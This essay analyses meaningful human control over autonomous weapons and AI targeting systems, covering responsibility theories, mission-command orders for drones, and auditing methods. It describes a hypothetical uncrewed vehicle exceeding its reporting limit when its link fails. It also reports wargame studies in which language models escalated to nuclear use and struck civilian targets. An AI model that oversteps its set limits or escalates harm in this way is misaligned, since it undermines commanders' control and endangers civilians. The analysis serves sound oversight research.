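Wood's test is whether a system extends its user's will or replaces it. The user understands a will-extending system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and to narrow the range of possible results. With a will-offloading system, people defer to the machine's output and stop deciding for themselves.

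For example, an anti-tank weapon might reliably tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent user would keep it away from building sites and farms, or launch it at night when farmers are at home. The user could also set what the weapon's sensors must detect before it fires, and how long it may fly. Wood calls setting these rules the "policy loop", a term from Sean Welsh. In the "firing loop", the weapon carries them out. People need to be in the policy loop, so a weapon that nobody supervises or can recall may still be under meaningful control, with its users remaining "authors of all outcomes". Wood assumes that users act in good faith, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

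Decision-support systems are Wood's main example of offloading, because an officer who defers to every recommendation no longer makes moral choices. Wood grants that good design and training can prevent this. Even so, the argument reverses the usual ranking of systems by their distance from human approval. A drone that attacks without human approval may be under better control than a list on which an officer approves every name. The testimony about Lavender supports this, but the Israeli experiments count somewhat against it, because the soldiers were reluctant to approve the AI's recommendations.

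Time is a difficulty for Wood's view that a weapon extends its user's will. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, a newer version of the Harpy can search for radars for up to nine hours. Throughout that time, it extends the will its user had at launch. If the reason for the attack disappears in the second hour, the weapon could keep searching for another seven hours for a purpose that nobody holds any more.

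The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich defines a commander as controlling an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not occur without the order. Amoroso and Tamburrini make the related point that, to rely on this definition, the commander must know that the real situation resembles the expected one. The commander quickly becomes less sure of this when fighters and civilians are moving about. Wood would answer by setting tighter limits, which is sensible but makes the weapon less useful.

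The distinction also cannot be applied to a weapon in isolation. A planner may send drones to a grid square because a decision-support system recommended it. If she accepted the recommendation without thinking, the drones faithfully carry out her order, but she had already left the decision to the system.

### One strike, four versions

Suppose drones destroy a truck that their software mistook for an army truck, killing the farmer who owned it. The strike could have happened in four ways.

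- **Approval and authorship.** An officer helped to plan the operation, which is meant to stop shells crossing a bridge tonight. She knows what the software tends to confuse, studies the images and approves the strike.
- **Approval only.** An officer receives the truck on a list that software compiled under an old standing order. Nobody at headquarters can say why trucks in this district matter. He has 20 seconds and says yes.
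- **Authorship only.** A planner confines the drones to one road for two hours, and to heavy vehicles heading for the bridge during a curfew. She knows their weaknesses and launches them. Nobody approves the attack on this truck.
- **Neither.** Headquarters launches the drones every night under the old order, because the schedule says so. They find and attack trucks without asking.

None of the theories discusses this strike, but their principles suggest who would be responsible.

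| Version | Sparrow | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Wood | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and authorship | The officer, less clearly the more she relied on the software | The officer | The officer | The officer, jointly with others who contributed |
| Approval only | Doubtful, since he relied on the software for nearly everything | Perhaps nobody | Unclear, since he handed over the decision | Those who fielded the software knowing its faults, and perhaps the officer |
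| Authorship only | The planner if the drones are like artillery; nobody if they truly choose | The planner, if the drones respond well enough to her reasons | The planner | The planner and whoever authorised the drones |
| Neither | Nobody, if the drones truly choose | Nobody | Headquarters, for negligence | Headquarters, which should have known the risk |

Being responsible does not always mean deserving blame. The officer who planned the operation and studied the images may have made a mistake that any careful person would have made. She would still be the right person to explain it to the farmer's family.

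The theories and official policy disagree about the hurried approval and the unapproved attack. On the accounts of Wood and of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, it is easier to find a responsible person for the strike that nobody approved than for the one that an officer approved without knowing why. Simpson, who takes a similar view of hurried approvals, imagines an operator who must hold down a button while a ship's gun engages 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds. She is in the loop, but blaming her for a mistake would be exploitative, though convenient for the navy. Responsibility would lie mainly with those who authorised the system and regulate its use.

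This is a strong argument for authorship, but the comparison favors the planner because the officer has only 20 seconds. With half an hour and a clear picture of vegetables in the back of the truck, he might save the farmer, which the planner's drones would not do. An approval can be worth having because it prevents a death, even when it does little to settle who is responsible if someone is killed.

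Real cases also rarely involve approval alone, because somebody has usually set a policy, even if the approver had no part in it. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, then under all these theories, much of the blame would fall on the commanders who set the policy.

### Who the co-authors could be

"Co-authorship" could mean that several people share the authorship of an act, or that a person shares it with a machine.

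Miller's account of joint action explains how people can share responsibility. For example, a soldier reports a man digging by a road, a drone crew studies the video and concludes that he is laying a bomb, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each acts to achieve a goal they all share, and each holds that goal only because the others do. Miller concludes that each is morally responsible for the death, jointly with the others. On this view, involving another person does not reduce anyone else's responsibility.

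In the truck strike, the minister who chose the war, the planner who chose the district and the officer who chose the truck could be co-authors in this sense, even though none of them holds the whole purpose. Designers fit less easily, because an engineer who trained the software three years earlier may never have heard of the bridge. She shares the goal of destroying army trucks and sparing other trucks, so she is answerable for how well the software tells them apart, but hardly for the decision to attack in this district.

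The way these systems work gives some support to the reading that includes machines. Simpson cites a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The program estimated a one-in-10,000 chance that a human would have played the move, which helped it win the game. If a commander adopted an equally strange plan proposed by a military system, the idea would not have come from a human. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, draws on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who treats a chimpanzee and the stick it uses to knock down a banana as a "collective" that acts as one.

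Miller denies that a machine can take part in a joint action. Software that identifies bomb-layers will label the man whether or not anyone fires. It does not aim at his death, or at sparing him if he is innocent, and it cannot act for the sake of a moral end. A bored human analyst might not care either, but we could blame her for that.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser similarly argue that autonomous weapons cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both their argument and Sparrow's. One could object that if a machine truly makes decisions, it should answer for them, and if it does not, its behaviour is the work of the people who built and sent it. Sparrow uses child soldiers to show that something can fall between these two cases. The example works for children, but whether any machine resembles a child in the relevant way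 is much less certain.

Much of the disagreement arises because "author" can mean either the source of an idea or the person who answers for it. Machines are already authors in the first sense, but only something that can bear responsibility can be an author in the second. Calling a targeting system a moral co-author because it shaped the plan confuses the two senses. This is dangerous because a commander could then assign part of the blame to something that can't bear it. Moral co-authorship is therefore most defensible as a relation among people, who may use a machine's ideas but must be able to give their own reasons for adopting them.

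### Dignity and the burden of killing

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even if a person were responsible for every death. Sparrow (2016) argues in *Robots and respect* that even in war we must acknowledge the personhood of those we deal with, and that a decision to kill must be compatible with this. When a weapon attacks autonomously, no person has decided whether the target should live or die. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote his conclusion that the absence of human intention "appears profoundly disrespectful".

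The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a lion shows its prey no disrespect, and neither does a robot following its program. Amoroso and Tamburrini find that her reply confuses checking whether a target is legitimate with valuing a human life. The lion is also a poor comparison because nobody sent it. Any disrespect in an autonomous attack comes from the people who launched the weapon and chose not to consider whom it would kill.

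Understood this way, dignity does not clearly favour approval steps. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male has formed an intention to kill him, but has barely acknowledged him as a person. A planner who releases a weapon over a district has not thought about him at all. The dignity argument supports an attentive decision about a particular human being. Few artillery crews have ever made such a decision either. The argument has little force against a gun that shoots down missiles, because its targets are not people.

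A second objection concerns the people who do the killing. Paul Scharre, whom Alexander quotes, writes that "someone should bear the moral burden of war" and asks what sort of people we would be if we gave that responsibility to machines. He also recognises that, judged by suffering alone, it would be better if machines killed, because fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury, the damage to a person's conscience from doing, seeing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs.

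Alexander, a US Navy officer, doubts that machines would spare soldiers this injury. Marines learn to think of their rifles as part of themselves, and commanders feel responsible for what their troops do out of sight. An operator who works closely with an autonomous weapon might feel responsible for its victims in the same way. The argument is theoretical, and Alexander offers no measurements. If it is right, some operators will feel guilty about deaths they neither chose nor could have prevented.

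That kind of guilt helps no one. The burden of killing is worth preserving mainly because it makes people hesitate, which it can do only if it falls on someone able to hold back. This gives a reason for authorship that also protects soldiers. The people who decide what a weapon may attack should expect to bear the burden of what it does, rather than leave it to whoever was watching the screen.

### Amoroso and Tamburrini's three roles

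Amoroso and Tamburrini combine these concerns in a model that gives people three roles. As "fail-safe actors", they prevent a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians. As "accountability attractors", they meet the conditions for criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks the law. As "moral agency enactors", they ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives.

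A human can serve as a fail-safe because people and machines make different kinds of mistakes. In tests, image software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that hardly any person would make. A weapon could outperform soldiers on average and still make a disastrous mistake that an ordinary soldier would have caught.

To fill all three roles, the model requires by default that a person select each target or choose among several that a program suggests. Approving a target that a program has selected is a lower level of control, which states could permit only by international agreement. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it when planners have already picked the target and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed, and in places without civilians, such as deserts and the high seas. Supervision with only a veto might be acceptable for defences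 against missiles and other objects.

They reject weapons that choose targets with no human involvement after launch, unless the limits on space and time are so tight that the choice is really the human's. They would accept a salvo of missiles ordered to destroy one particular line of tanks, but not a missile that searches a "kill box" for anything matching a target description. The British Brimstone missile could originally work only in the second way, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could select the target.

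Wood would probably say that the user of a well-chosen kill box has control. The two sides disagree more about how much can change between launch and impact than about principle.

The model requires some authorship and some approval, and its strict default is appropriate while nobody can yet predict these weapons well. Its weakest part is the fail-safe role, which depends on people noticing the machine's mistakes. Amoroso and Tamburrini want explainable systems and operators who know the systems' limits, but the experiments on reviewers suggest that explanations can also make people more willing to accept bad advice.

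### Soldiers who follow other people's purposes

The most serious objection to authorship is that soldiers have never had much of it. Politicians choose the wars they fight in and generals choose the objectives, and Schieman notes that "their ends are not strictly their own". During the Second World War, General Curtis LeMay's bombers burned down Japanese cities. Robert McNamara, who helped plan the raids, later said he and LeMay had behaved as war criminals. Schieman has never heard anyone suggest prosecuting the bombardiers. They did not set the objective, and from their aircraft they could not have weighed its harm against its benefits.

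If a person can control an attack only by being the author of its purpose, then bombardiers did not control their attacks, because others set the purpose. It would be odd to demand more of an officer who approves a drone strike than of one who fires a cannon. This objection defeats any version of the authorship view that requires everyone who approves an attack to have set its aim.

A more modest version requires only that the aim, reasons and limits of each attack be traceable to people who set them and can still change them. LeMay's raids meet this standard, which shows that authorship does not make a purpose good. The modest version also requires the approver to understand the purpose well enough to notice when it no longer applies. Armies have long expected this. Schieman observes that soldiers who lose contact with headquarters should work out what to do from the commander's intent,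 whereas a Captor mine could not be expected to do the same.

The objection also overlooks that obedient soldiers can still refuse an order or report a crime. Justin Watt, a private in Green's unit, learned of the murders second-hand and reported them while serving alongside the killers. He had set none of the war's purposes, but he could tell when his comrades had betrayed them. An army that replaces analysts and gunners with software has fewer people who could do what Watt did, even if its generals state the same aims as before.

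Simpson presses the objection from the other direction, arguing that if a decision-support system is known to produce better results with fewer deaths, commanders have a duty to follow its recommendations even when they cannot see the reasons. Soldiers have always risked their lives on orders that nobody explained, and Simpson would put commanders in much the same position. But a private can assume that the officer who gave an unexplained order had a reason for it, while a commander who follows the system can say only that it is usually right. That may be enough when the goal is fixed and anyone can measure success, as in shooting down missiles, but not when the recommendation involves how many civilians to endanger for a bridge, because a record of winning battles does not show that the system weighed those lives in a way that the commander, or anyone else, would be prepared to defend.

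## Setting a commander's purpose in advance

A commander could defend how a machine weighed lives against a bridge if the commander had decided in advance how much each should count. Armies already give orders to people in roughly this way under mission command, the practice behind Hinote's command algorithms. Several writers want to extend mission command to machines.

### Mission command

A superior who uses mission command states the purpose, decides which risks are worth taking, and leaves the means to subordinates. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the Prussian army of about 150 years ago. NATO has since adopted it for the whole alliance, though Western armies differ considerably in how they apply it. Australian doctrine summarises it as "what not how". Subordinates also have a duty of "disciplined initiative", which means acting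 on their own judgement, within the commander's intent, when circumstances change.

This model appeals to people who want authorship without constant approval. Suppose a captain loses radio contact, finds the planned route flooded and takes another. The colonel did not approve the new route, but the captain is still carrying out the colonel's purpose, and few people would say the colonel had lost control of the company. Hepworth and colleagues think a machine could take the captain's place. They object that meaningful human control, as usually understood, requires a supervisor who can watch and step in, which wastes much of the machine's autonomy and gives the enemy a radio link to jam.

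But the captain and the colonel have probably trained together and have reasons to trust each other. In a 2020 paper for the Association of the United States Army, the analyst Bunker concluded that a machine could not satisfy the mission command principle of mutual trust, and could only partly satisfy those of shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues upgrade those four to a pass, with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They base this largely on a fictional mission they wrote in which the machine understands its orders, so they haven't shown that machines can do this.

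### Three ways to write the order

Three other proposals differ from Hinote's, and from each other, in what the commander has to write.

The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), which starts from the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they want withheld once they can no longer decide. An advance control directive would do something similar for machines that act too fast, too slowly or in numbers too large for anyone to follow. Devitt argues that a justified autonomous weapon would need such a directive, but does not argue that any particular weapon is justified.

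A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. In simulations, they would slow down a cyber attack or speed up months of undersea surveillance so that people could follow each decision. The directive would cover what the system can do, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk. It would also separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's. In the field, the system would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and take only actions the commander had already authorised. When contact resumed, it would send the commander a record of its actions. Devitt leaves the details to each country and sets no general rule for when the system must stop and ask a person.

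Hepworth and colleagues prefer an order like those soldiers receive. In their story, a commander sends a badly wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle. The vehicle proposes three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly under cover. He tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed and to notify him, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. The vehicle repeats the order back. When dust on the trail forces it to slow down, it does so on its own authority, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle tries to notify the commander, but the message fails and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway through.

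Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and it probably is, since the patient could die if the ambulance stayed where it was. But the rule for consulting a person failed the first time the vehicle needed it, and the vehicle then selected which of the commander's wishes to give up. A weapon that treated its limits the same way might exceed a limit on civilian harm because it had lost its link. What a machine does when nobody answers should depend on how much harm waiting would cause, so an ambulance should usually keep going, while a weapon should usually hold fire.

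In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) move furthest from the spoken order by proposing to build the commander's intent into the software. They argue in *Losing the Loop* that software narrows the choices before a person decides. They prefer building in intent to having a person approve every earlier step, which would be too slow.

Annett and Giordano's article in Breaking Defense represents a system's behaviour as a spectrum of frequencies, A(f). Low frequencies stand for things that seldom change, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), turns each band up or down according to priorities, acceptable risk and conditions, much like the equaliser on a stereo. The result, S(f), is what the system does, although a caption in the article instead labels it supervisory constraints.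 People set the weights and constraints and are accountable for them. The article mentions conditions for moving between modes of control but gives no explicit rule for returning a decision to a person. The editors of a US Army blog introduced the follow-up, *The Evolution of the Loop* (October 2026), as a way to reconcile mission command with decisions at machine speed.

### An order to hold a river

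Suppose a commander's infantry need until dawn to withdraw from the east bank of a river. Enemy tanks on the west bank could cross at a ford and cut them off. At midnight she orders a group of armed drones to stop armoured vehicles from crossing the river before dawn and to make no strikes near a hospital on the west bank. None of the three proposals discusses this order, but each suggests how to handle it.

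| Proposal | What the commander provides | How the drones apply it | When a person decides again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devitt | A directive that turns "near" into 500 metres and covers rehearsed scenarios, such as tanks at the ford or tanks sheltering by the hospital | They match what they detect to a scenario and take the authorised action | After the mission, unless the directive includes an earlier trigger |
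| Hepworth and colleagues | The order in ordinary language, with its reason, its limits and the points at which to report | They repeat it back, propose plans and choose the means | When they are about to exceed a limit, if the link works |
| Annett and Giordano | A fixed ban around the hospital, and weights for the withdrawal, the risks and the drones' own survival | They adjust their positions and targets continually | No explicit rule |

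At 3.40 a.m., nine armoured personnel carriers leave a village six kilometres from the ford, taking villagers away from the fighting. At 20 kilometres an hour, they will reach the ford in 18 minutes. Their road stays at least a kilometre from the hospital, and the drones' software correctly identifies them as armoured vehicles.

The order as written requires an attack, but its purpose does not. The vehicles are armoured, about to cross before dawn and nowhere near the hospital. But the commander wanted to keep tanks away from her infantry, and a column of villagers will not cut anyone off. She would call off the strike at once if she knew, and the rule of proportionality would very likely forbid it. A human subordinate could guess that she would call it off, because her ban on strikes near the hospital shows that she wants to spare civilians. Software that treats the ban only as a distance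 of 500 metres would not apply it to villagers on a road.

Each proposal could miss the problem. Under the directive, the drones would hold fire only if the planners had rehearsed the case of evacuees in military vehicles. Otherwise the column would match the scenario of armour at the ford. The reporting limits of Hepworth and colleagues would detect drones that strayed from the plan, but the plan is to attack the column, so nothing would trigger a call. In the spectrum model, news about who is inside the carriers is a fast-changing local signal, and a weighting meant to keep the drones on their mission could reduce its influence.

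Drones that had learned to put purpose first, as in the ambulance case, might make the opposite mistake and attack when the letter of their orders forbids it. Suppose real tanks park 300 metres from the hospital and wait. Attacking them would serve the purpose but violate the letter. Under a one-way rule, drones could rely on the purpose to hold fire when the letter permits an attack, but never to attack when the letter forbids it. They could then use some initiative without widening their own authority.

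Research on disobedient machines gives this idea some support. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) considers when an agent should override an instruction to serve the plan behind it. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) warns that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe, but adds that people must be able to override its refusals in at least some situations.

Holding fire is also risky. Soldiers often ride on top of armoured vehicles, and at night a thermal camera may not distinguish them from villagers. If the drones hold fire whenever they detect passengers, the enemy may start putting passengers on its tanks, and the infantry could die because the drones wrongly held fire. With 18 minutes available, the drones should ask the commander. If they might lose contact with her, she must decide beforehand whether she would rather risk killing villagers or sparing enemy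 tanks. That decision may be the most important part of the order, and it is easy to leave out.

She may also misread what the drones do, just as Hinote's subordinates might mistake a malfunction for a new tactic. If the drones abandon the ford and fly north, they may have found tanks heading for another crossing, or they may have misinterpreted the order. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) adds that this confusion spreads as each level of command gives new tasks to the level below.

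### The argument from speed

Supporters of advance orders often argue that human approval is too slow. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that software can cut the time for observing and analysing almost to nothing, but a person at the deciding step keeps the whole cycle at human pace, so an enemy that removes the person will act first. The clearest case is cyber defence. The piece cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. A patch that waits overnight for a reviewer may come too late. Missile defence can leave only seconds to respond, and Devitt uses it as an example of events too fast for a person to contribute much at the time.

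This is a good argument against some approval steps, but it doesn't show that authorship is needed. A gun on factory settings fires as quickly as one whose commander spent a week in simulation, so a navy that cared only about speed could remove the approval and put nothing in its place. The main reason to write the order carefully is that someone must answer for the result. Hurry can also undermine authorship, because preparation takes time, and planners were short of time before the Minab strike.

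Speed also matters most when the purpose is simple. A ship's crew hardly needs to debate whether to stop incoming missiles, and engineers can usually undo a bad patch on an isolated machine. The piece in The Cipher Brief distinguishes reversible from irreversible actions for this reason, and recommends that people keep most decisions. The column at the river is different because 18 minutes is long enough for a radio call. If the drones cannot make that call, the cause is a broken link. The commander could plan for that by shortening the mission, keeping the drones within range or accepting that they will hold fire. Treating this as a problem of speed would make these options easy to overlook.

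The piece gives the authorship view more support when it discusses reviewers who cannot check what they approve. It reports that Microsoft employed "digital escorts" in the United States to enter code changes on government systems on behalf of more skilled engineers in China, and that the escorts often did not understand the changes. Such a review adds delay without adding safety. The piece recommends that armed forces either make the review genuine or admit that the decision is autonomous and design controls to match. The second option at least requires someone to write those controls.

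### How language models treat written aims

All three proposals depend on machines following intent that someone has written down. Language models will probably read many of these orders. Davidovic notes that they can interpret goals in plain language without anyone programming the goals beforehand. Several researchers have put models in charge of countries in simulated crises. The researchers were not testing whether models obey a commander, but their results are the closest evidence available.

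In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had one small model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries over 14 simulated days, with ten runs for each set-up. The countries chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for peace moves to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average escalation score per country was 6.37. Adding a summary of about 50 words on escalation research lowered this score by only 8%. Asking the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting lowered it by 57%, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. Written guidance can therefore change behaviour a good deal, and asking the model to work through an aim did much more than giving it background to read.

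However, lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had nearly as large an effect. It reduced escalation by 48%, even though the setting contains no information about what anyone wants. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, which matters because the commander at the river needs to stop the tanks as well as limit escalation.

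In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave more capable models conflicting aims. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher, although the scale also ranks some threats above limited use. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing, even though one leader's profile listed "avoiding war" as a primary concern, along with credibility and the cohesion of alliances.

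This does not show that the models ignored their instructions. In one scenario, they were told that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The game's rules also gave territory to whichever side escalated further. The models were given several unranked aims, so they had to rank them themselves, as a human subordinate would. A commander who cares more about the hospital than the ford should therefore write that down.

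Payne's result on deadlines is more worrying for the river order, which has to be carried out before dawn. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, and 21 games is a small sample. All three models now have more capable successors, so the exact percentages matter less than the possibility that a deadline can change how a model treats its other instructions. Drones that respect the hospital ban at midnight also need to be tested at five in the morning, when the deadline is close and tanks are at the water's edge.

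Models also differ in how often they choose civilian targets. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 crisis simulations with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three chose some civilian targets, but LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models' tolerance for civilian harm rose by about two-thirds between the early and late turns. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model is a choice about legal and moral risk, but the commander at the river probably had no part in that choice.

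A direct test would compare how models and people respond to the same order. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) used a suitable design, giving six models the same reading and options that human players had received in four university simulations. Researchers could likewise give officers and models the river order, introduce the evacuees and count how often each group attacks.

### Unspoken intent, stale plans and the engineers

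Commanders never write down everything they want. The river order doesn't mention villagers in armoured carriers, or a tank crew trying to surrender, because any sensible officer would know what to do. Stanford FSI's essay *Who Holds the Reins?* asks whether machines can understand intent as people do and keep to it throughout an operation.

Language models may be able to fill many of these gaps. Davidovic imagines a commander who tells an AI agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage. Nobody has programmed the agent for this search, but it finds that three cameras have picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothing. Such an agent might well detect the villagers and infer that the commander would want to spare them. But it would then be acting on something she had not written, and she could not be sure what else it would infer. Human subordinates pose the same problem,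 which is one reason armies train together for years. She would have to test a machine on many awkward cases before the operation.

Plans also go out of date. Devitt acknowledges this, citing extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change in ways nobody discussed. The Prussian general Moltke similarly wrote that no plan of war extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Devitt adds that a detailed plan in phases nearly led the British to disaster at Goose Green in the Falklands War. This example counts against the commander's directive itself, because a set of authorised actions for rehearsed scenarios looks more like that plan than like mission command. The Patriot batteries in Iraq had a comparable weakness, since their procedures were meant for a different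 kind of battle.

Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can have narrow limits, so commanders might authorise only the functions they can plan for. Orders can also expire. The river order should lapse at dawn, or earlier if the infantry finish withdrawing. But expiry would not have saved the villagers at 3.40. To protect them, the order would also need to state the assumptions it depends on, such as that the infantry are still on the east bank and the vehicles belong to an attacking force, and the drones would have to hold fire if one of those assumptions appeared false. The drones would sometimes misjudge this, but the commander would at least have specified what they should check.

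The last objection is that someone other than the commander translates the order. An engineer has to turn "near the hospital" into a distance and decide how confident the software must be before it classifies something as an armoured vehicle. Entering 200 metres instead of 500 changes the order more than most subordinates could. Annett and Giordano accept this, writing that authority shifts to "the design and calibration of decision environments". The piece in The Cipher Brief concludes that developers, testers and the officials who approve a system must bear more of the responsibility.

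Devitt wants commanders involved from the design stage, and suggests that a senior commander should understand and accept responsibility for every directive below them. But the most senior leaders would receive only a summary, and Devitt also argues, by analogy with medical consent, that a commander who signs with partial information has not made a free decision. In Wood's terms, a commander who signs a weighting function she can't interpret has handed over her will before the drones take off. She is in much the same position as an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds.

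She has more time than that officer, and she doesn't need to read the code. She can ask what the drones will do if the vehicles are carrying civilians, if tanks park beside the hospital or if she doesn't answer, and the engineers can run the system and show her. If she dislikes what she sees, they can change the settings and run it again before midnight.

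## How to test whether human control was real

At the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's September 2026 hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, five witnesses told members of the US House of Representatives how they would test whether people really control attacks that AI helps to plan. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, adding that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

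The commission opened with a story from Iraq, which Military Times recounts. Squad leader Nick Ellison was on patrol in Kirkuk in 2004 when he came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A log of that patrol would show the decision not to shoot, but only Ellison could explain why he made it.

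Mysyshyn wants testers to put systems under realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt them and whether investigators can trace their decisions. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, would ask how a system fails where forces will use it, and whether anyone can audit it afterwards. Chapa warned that in statistical systems a small change in the input can produce a very different output, and nobody may be able to reconstruct why. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon disclose AI's part in any incident in its annual report on civilian casualties, a disclosure the law does not now require. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment wants the Pentagon to collect data on whether AI-assisted systems identified the intended targets. He also pointed out that if commanders have decided to accept a certain level of civilian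 harm, the machine works within that decision. An audit that began with the officer's approval would miss that earlier decision.

Some House members had already proposed a test, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Their bill, introduced in July, would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, so the Pentagon could apparently choose oversight alone. Commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This requires more than a signature, but how much it helps depends on the source. The outdated label behind the Minab strike came from an ordinary intelligence record, so checking an AI's suggestion against that record would have confirmed the mistake.

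### Designing control that someone can measure

Auditors can apply such tests only if engineers have built systems that allow them. HFM-330, a NATO research group, worked on this for four years. Its report, the NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, came out in January 2026. The group distinguishes control in real time from control beforehand, control by one person from control by several, and direct from indirect control. It treats control as depending on people, machines and organisations together, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. It offers 17 methods for securing control, including design practices, measures of situational awareness and training. Its "holistic bowtie model" links the people using a machine to the organisation and society around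 them.

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by the British defence scientists Boardman and McNeish, draws on the group's work to list six things a person in control needs, each a matter of degree: freedom to choose among courses of action, a means of changing the system's behaviour, time to decide, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. An auditor could survey officers on these conditions, but those who overestimate their own understanding would give overly favourable answers. A better test would be to show them ten unfamiliar images, ask how the software will classify each one, and count the correct predictions.

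Boardman and McNeish also describe "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes people mainly to satisfy a policy or absorb the blame. To avoid it, they recommend spreading the work of control over the system's whole life. Before deployment, developers choose suitable training data and lawyers review the system. During an operation, commanders limit where and when it may act and set criteria for aborting. Afterwards, staff analyse incidents and revise the training. Boardman and McNeish reproduce a grid by Verdiesen and two colleagues that shows what governments, users and engineers do in each of these three periods. The grid is most useful to an auditor for its empty cells, which show where a group has no assigned work. For example, a force with thorough legal reviews and strict rules of engagement may still repeat the same error for years if nobody is assigned to study mistakes.

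*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, 2023) describes a method that makes human control a core objective of analysis, design and evaluation. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher who chairs several NATO groups on the subject, developed it with three colleagues. Designers use "team design patterns", templates for dividing work between people and machines, to compare arrangements before building anything. For the drones that hunt trucks, one pattern might have an officer approve each strike, and another might have a planner set limits while an officer watches. Evaluators then look at control over a long period and by several people, so they would start with the planner's limits rather than the moment a truck appears on a screen. The team tried some of these methods on an imagined search-and-rescue task with soldiers and robots, which is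 a gentler case than targeting.

Neither project sets a minimum standard for human control. The summary of a NATO Science and Technology Organization symposium on information warfare called for researchers to develop robust measures of meaningful human control, which suggests that they did not yet have such measures.

### Four properties, four questions

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to a checklist by turning the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that engineers can design for. Its examples are automated cars and AI-based hiring. The table turns each property into a question for a military auditor.

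| Property | Auditor's question | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| The system has explicit moral limits on where it should operate, and stays within them | Who wrote down the situations in which nobody should use this system, and did it stay out of them? | The manual covers weather and range but not crowds |
| People and AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | What does the officer think the software can't recognise, and do the test results agree? | The officer expects it to notice old data, and it does not |
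| The responsible people have the ability and authority to control it | Could this officer have stopped or changed this strike, with the time and skill available? | Yes on paper, but nobody had trained the officer to do it |
| Explicit links connect the AI's actions to people who know they are responsible | Whose decisions led to this strike, and did they know at the time that they would answer for it? | The software's settings changed in May, and no record shows who changed them |

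The question about ability rests on a rule that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier research: nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who has the final say over hiring but merely signs off the AI's recommendations breaks this rule, because someone who never assesses candidates lacks the ability to overrule the software well.

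The links between people and actions should be traceable in both directions. Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system, even years before its use, should know at the time that they are responsible for it. After a harmful result, investigators should be able to identify the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this is more demanding than the original tracing condition, but an auditor can't check what people understood if there is no evidence of it.

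On their account, a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but a system with all four may still fall short. They leave how much is enough to judgement in each context.

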